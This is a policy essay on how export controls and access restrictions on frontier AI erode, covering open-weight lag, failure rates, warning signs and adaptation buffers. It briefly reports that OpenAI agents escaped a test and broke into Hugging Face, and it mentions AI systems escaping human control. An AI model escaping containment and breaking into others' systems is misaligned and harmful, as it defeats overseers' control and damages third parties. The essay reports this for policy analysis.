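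Their basic model assumes that budgets stay the same and everyone learns of improvements at once. They argue that in practice the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept more of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

The leaders' advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task brings almost no benefit and everyone else can catch up. A specialised capability may also need so little compute that having more of it doesn't protect the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3.

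### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

Whether a steady lag is reassuring or alarming depends on what a restriction is meant to protect. Suppose the best closed model improves by one level a month and open-weight models are always six months behind. A government that wants its rivals to have worse models than its own achieves that indefinitely.

Now suppose models become dangerous at level 8, perhaps because they can break into hospital networks unaided. The closed model reaches that level in month 8 and an open-weight model reaches it in month 14. For six months the developer can keep the ability from the public, as far as its safeguards hold. After that anyone can download a model that has it, even though open-weight models are still six months behind the best models.

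Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. The lag estimates support this argument for any fixed capability, as long as somebody keeps publishing weights. The estimates don't show that controls are useless for keeping a lead, but they also don't show how much of the lead any restriction produced, because Epoch AI and AISI measured only its length.

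Beijing could lengthen the lag by forbidding Chinese companies to publish their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might do this if attackers used such models against Chinese interests. The lag would then depend on open-weight models from other countries. But a ban would only affect future models. Existing copies of Kimi K3 would stay on their owners' machines, and programmers could keep improving them.

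Many people can't run a large model when it is first published because they lack the hardware. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so a user would need about 20 H200 chips just to hold them. Most individuals can't afford that many chips, but a criminal group could rent them and any government could buy them. As chips and methods improve, smaller machines will run models that are just as capable.

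Publishing one model with a given capability therefore permanently ends the restriction on that capability, much as the publication of PGP did for skilled users of email encryption. For the models AISI tested, this took four to seven months from the closed model's release. A company or ministry that learns of a new capability only when attackers begin to use it has less time than that.

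## Planning for a control that may fail slowly or suddenly

Export controls and access restrictions rarely last, but a temporary one can still be worth imposing if it gives someone time to prepare. This argument has four premises:

1. The control delays the target.
2. The delay is long enough to matter.
3. Someone uses the time.
4. Once the control has gone, things are no worse than if it had never existed.

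The argument works only if all four premises hold. If each premise is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent.

### Does a control buy useful time?

People who doubt that a control will delay its target usually argue that someone else will supply the target. When the United Arab Emirates wanted hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, companies argued that China would offer the same deal if the United States refused. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that this was "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China could do. Her argument will weaken if Huawei's output grows. In *From Imposition to Lifting*, Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) estimate that complete trade sanctions cut trade between the target and the sanctioning states by 58 percent. The target's overall shortage is smaller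 if it can buy elsewhere, as Russia did.

Even if a control delays access, the delay may be too short. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner writes that a task that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones in cyber skills by only a few months. That is enough time for some purposes. According to Anthropic, the software industry's convention is to publish a new flaw 90 days after its discovery, so a lag of four to seven months leaves time for at least one round of repairs. It isn't enough for a water utility that has to find security staff, because training them could take years, as Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing*. For the chip controls, it is hard to say how long a delay would be enough, because there has been very little agreement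 on what those controls are for, according to Toner in an interview with Wiblin.

There is some evidence on whether people use the time before a control fails. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. It also used its models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 marked as fixed.

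Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports 75 patches by 22 May. If that figure and Anthropic's cover the same kinds of flaw, maintainers have been fixing about 100 a month, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take more than three and a half years. But some of these reports are wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities.

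Defenders have used the time poorly so far, but it is still useful. Maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first. They mainly lack people to check reports and write patches, and money can ease that shortage. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals.

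A control can also leave people worse off if they come to depend on it. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the disease largely out of the country for two years. China's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and many old people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Restrictions can also hurt defenders while they are in force. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls current limits on model access likely counterproductive for security in the long run. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. Aspen Digital reports that safeguards on commercial models then blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating the break-in, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

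A control that fails should be compared with having had no control. Without its COVID-19 restrictions, China would have faced its wave of infections before anyone had a vaccine. Much of the harm after a control fails comes from not preparing, which is avoidable. Exporters' losses may be harder to avoid. Kwon and colleagues found that trade rose above its earlier level after sanctions that had lasted six years or less, but showed little sign of recovering after longer ones. A control that provides a long delay may therefore cause exporters to lose the market permanently.

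### Two controls that give three years on average

How a control fails can matter as much as the average time it gains. For example, two controls might each give an average of three years of full denial. A declining control starts at full strength and loses its effect evenly over six years. A fragile control works perfectly until it fails completely, with a constant failure rate of one third a year.

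With a constant rate, the risk of failure in the coming month is the same however long the control has lasted. The chance that it still holds after t years is

e^(−t/3)

This gives a 28 percent chance that it has gone within one year and a 49 percent chance that it has gone within two.

| Time since the start | Declining control: effect left | Fragile control: chance that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
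| 6 months | 92% | 85% |
| 1 year | 83% | 72% |
| 2 years | 67% | 51% |
| 3 years | 50% | 37% |
| 6 years | 0% | 14% |

Suppose a defence takes two years to build, and work starts on the first day. Under the declining control, the target obtains over those two years what it could have bought in four months without a control. Under the fragile control, it has a 51 percent chance of obtaining nothing. If the fragile control fails before the defence is ready, the target has unrestricted access for an average of 13 months. Across both outcomes, the average is about six and a half months of unrestricted access. The declining control is therefore better for this defence if the danger grows with the quantity the target gets.

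The fragile control can be better if a small supply is enough to do harm. Under the declining control, an attacker who needs a fifth of the supply available without any control can get it after about 14 months, ten months before the defence is ready. The fragile control has an even chance of stopping that attacker until the defence is ready. But if the attacker needs more than a third of the supply, the declining control always holds until then.

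Planners who wait for evidence of failure do much worse under the fragile control. If they start work when the declining control leaks 10 percent, about seven months in, it still has 57 percent of its effect when they finish two years later. If they start only when the fragile control fails, they have no protection during the two years of work.

Planners should therefore start at once and first build whatever gives the most protection. A partial defence that takes one year has a 72 percent chance of being ready in time. Halving the failure rate would give the full two-year defence the same chance, so planners can compare the cost of guarding the control better with the cost of building faster.

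A long record of success is no reassurance if planners already know a control's failure rate. Usually they don't, so a period without failure is evidence that the rate is low. For example, if they think rates of one sixth and one half per year are equally likely, two years without failure should raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50 to 66 percent.

### Signs that a control is weakening

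Exceptions are easy to count. A rise in them shows that members find a control costly, but not what they will do about it. Exceptions for trade with China jumped in 1956, and about a year later Britain abandoned the differential. CoCom's exceptions also multiplied in the 1970s, but its members then tightened their controls.

Black-market prices are more informative when analysts also know how much the target is buying. If the premium falls while purchases rise, smuggling has probably become easier. If both fall, the target may want less. A rising premium with falling purchases suggests that enforcement is working, while a rise in both suggests stronger demand. Analysts seldom have good figures for either, and when the controlled item is a file, there may be no black market to watch before the first leak.

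The gap between controlled and freely available products gives the best warning of technical erosion. Analysts can measure it without knowing anyone's intentions, and the Stanford study of supercomputers used it to make an accurate forecast several years ahead. The gap gives less warning when it can close in one step, for example when buyers learn to link computers or a developer publishes a model.

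Public dissent within a coalition often comes late. Britain privately told the United States that it might leave, then announced its decision eighteen months later. Elections may give more notice. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, found that states imposing sanctions are more likely to give up when their own leadership changes or when they are politically aligned with the target.

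Enforcement capacity can fall before leakage rises, so a decline in capacity is a useful early sign. An enforcement budget means little unless analysts compare it with the trade officials have to watch. Response time may be a better measure than budget. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, which is long enough for a trader to find several other routes.

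These signs are most useful for detecting gradual erosion and growing discontent, but none would give much warning that someone was about to steal a model's weights.

### How long sanctions and cartels last

Planners can get a rough starting estimate of the failure rate from research on how long sanctions last. In the database that Kwon and colleagues use, sanctions last about 5.5 years on average. If they ended at a constant rate, 17 percent would end within one year and 30 percent within two.

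Many of those endings aren't failures, because sanctions also end when the target gives in. Attia and colleagues therefore analysed separately why targets gave in and why the countries imposing sanctions gave up. Targets were more likely to give in when their economies were weak and their politics volatile, but these factors did little to explain why the countries imposing sanctions gave up. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) also found that different factors predict the two outcomes. *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions* reports that cutting foreign aid makes targets give in sooner, but that this effect fades as their governments adjust.

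Most sanctions are meant to change a government's behaviour, while many technology controls are meant to slow its progress. A technology control can stop working long before it legally ends, so these durations probably overstate how long its protection lasts.

Cartels resemble supplier coalitions more closely, since each member can profit by breaking the agreement. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many broke up quickly and others lasted more than a decade. New competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems for them than cheating. If the lifetimes of export controls vary as widely, few controls would last close to the average, and one that survived its early years might be safer than a constant failure rate implies.

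### Why signals from ecology may not work

Ecologists have looked for statistical signs that a system, such as a clear lake about to turn murky, is close to a tipping point. Near that point, the forces that restore the lake to its usual state grow weaker, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Measurements of the lake then vary more, and each one resembles the one before it more closely.

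A simple model shows why. Let x be the lake's distance from its normal state, and suppose a share a of that distance remains at the next measurement, plus a random shock:

x(next) = a × x + shock

If the shocks have variance s², the variance of x settles at s² / (1 − a²). As recovery slows and a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3s² to 5.3s².

Detecting the change takes many regular measurements, but trade statistics are often monthly or yearly, and they leave out what smugglers hide. With ten yearly figures, the standard error of an estimate of a is around 0.3, nearly as large as the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Officials may also tighten the control when they see a jump in leakage, whereas measuring a lake doesn't change how it behaves.

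The signals also depend on a slow loss of resilience before the tipping point. A coalition under growing strain may lose resilience this way, but a control that ends through an election or a theft may not. The fragile control in the earlier example would give no signal, because its condition doesn't change before it fails.

Analysts may still find it useful to measure how long officials take to bring leakage back down after a new route opens. If that takes longer each time, the control is probably losing its ability to recover.

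### Barnett's classification of what governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they one day decided it had become too dangerous to continue, which is a broader question than whether a particular control will last. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to stop and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

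| Reversal | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or large gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes |
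| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings assume the kind of restraint set out in a proposed international agreement that Barnett helped to write. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the compute limit less effective, and inspect one another. Existing models could stay in use unless they were catastrophically dangerous, which Barnett takes to include models that could help build a dangerous successor.

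The regime focuses on training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a state can't easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, since training creates many copies on different machines. Barnett therefore rates even developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

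Most pathways in the top row involve knowledge or files that people can copy, while most in the bottom row depend on decisions that people can change. This fits the history of export controls. But damage done during a reversible failure may last. Barnett's table shows that evasion of chip monitoring could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, which governments would still have to deal with even if they later repaired the monitoring.

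The classification doesn't cover how fast each change would happen, and the ratings are one researcher's judgements. A government that wanted only to slow a rival's progress, or to make developers liable for harm, might rate the same events differently. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring matters less for governments willing to accept a lower level of safety.

Barnett also says there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a sufficiently dangerous model. He concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, keeping production concentrated and developing ways to monitor how data centres use their machines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns of the burdens of extraordinary measures. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades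 of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. The case for early action is therefore strongest for steps that impose little burden and are useful under many policies, such as recording where large numbers of chips go. It is weaker for limits on research, which are burdensome from the start and hard to enforce.

### Designing a control that will eventually fail

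Scheduled reviews help against technical erosion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so even raising the threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would keep pace for only about 20 months. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but sets no formula or timetable for doing so. With a fixed review date, officials would have to decide whether to change it, but lobbyists would also know when to press their case.

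Reviewers could assess society's defences as well as the technology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the acceptable risk of releasing a model on how much harm society can absorb at the time, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year might be acceptable a few years later. This would be difficult to judge now because efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

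A narrow control list lets officials concentrate on the few goods they can track, and it gives coalition members less reason to complain. Toner argues that chip controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement but could limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands. However, a narrow list may leave out something that later proves important, such as the centrifuge parts that Pakistan bought in Europe.

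Verification helps officials notice both slow leakage and sudden cheating, but the more ambitious methods take years to develop. Location checks could arrive fairly soon, but counting the operations a chip performs is harder. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. A control that fails at the fragile control's rate has only a 7 to 16 percent chance of lasting that long, so work on verification needs to begin well before a government depends on it.

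Agreed exit terms can turn a sudden departure into one that others can prepare for. If the fragile control could end only after a year's notice, the chance of its ending before the two-year defence was ready would fall from 49 to 28 percent. A notice period would not protect against theft, however, and a member in a hurry might ignore it. An automatic expiry date has a different weakness, because the target knows how long to wait. The end would be harder to predict if members had to review the control and then decide whether to renew it. Attia and Grauvogel (2022) recorded the expiry terms of sanctions by the EU, the UN, the United States and regional organisations from 1990 to 2018, so researchers could test whether such terms affect how sanctions end.

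### The adaptation buffer

Once people have downloaded a model, no review or exit clause can recall it, so the main protection against that kind of failure is to prepare beforehand. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available.

The buffer matters because a restriction may preserve a lead for a long time but can only temporarily withhold a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary garden soil contained enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people while achieving less and less. She thinks a permanent ban on access to a fixed AI capability would have the same problem, and that society should therefore restrict access for a limited time and use that time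 to prepare.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and argue that it becomes more important as more developers appear and access gets harder to limit. For cyberattacks, adaptation could mean helping power and water companies improve their security. For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. These measures would help against ordinary outbreaks even if the predicted attack never came.

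Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping the newest models private for a while, or by forecasting the capability sooner. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after a closed model. If tests reveal the coming capability six months before the closed model's release, defenders have ten to thirteen months to prepare. The forecast adds about as much time as the restriction does, without keeping the model from anyone. A defence that takes two years to build would still not be ready in time.

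A buffer also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that keeping models private delays their benefits, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides people into those who have access and those who don't. Toner doesn't expect the strategy to work if several threats arrive at once, and she is much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

The buffer may also be shorter than the lag between models suggests. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Something like this may have begun. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos, a security researcher, reproduced some of Mythos's findings by connecting older commercial models to software that gave them tools and a memory.
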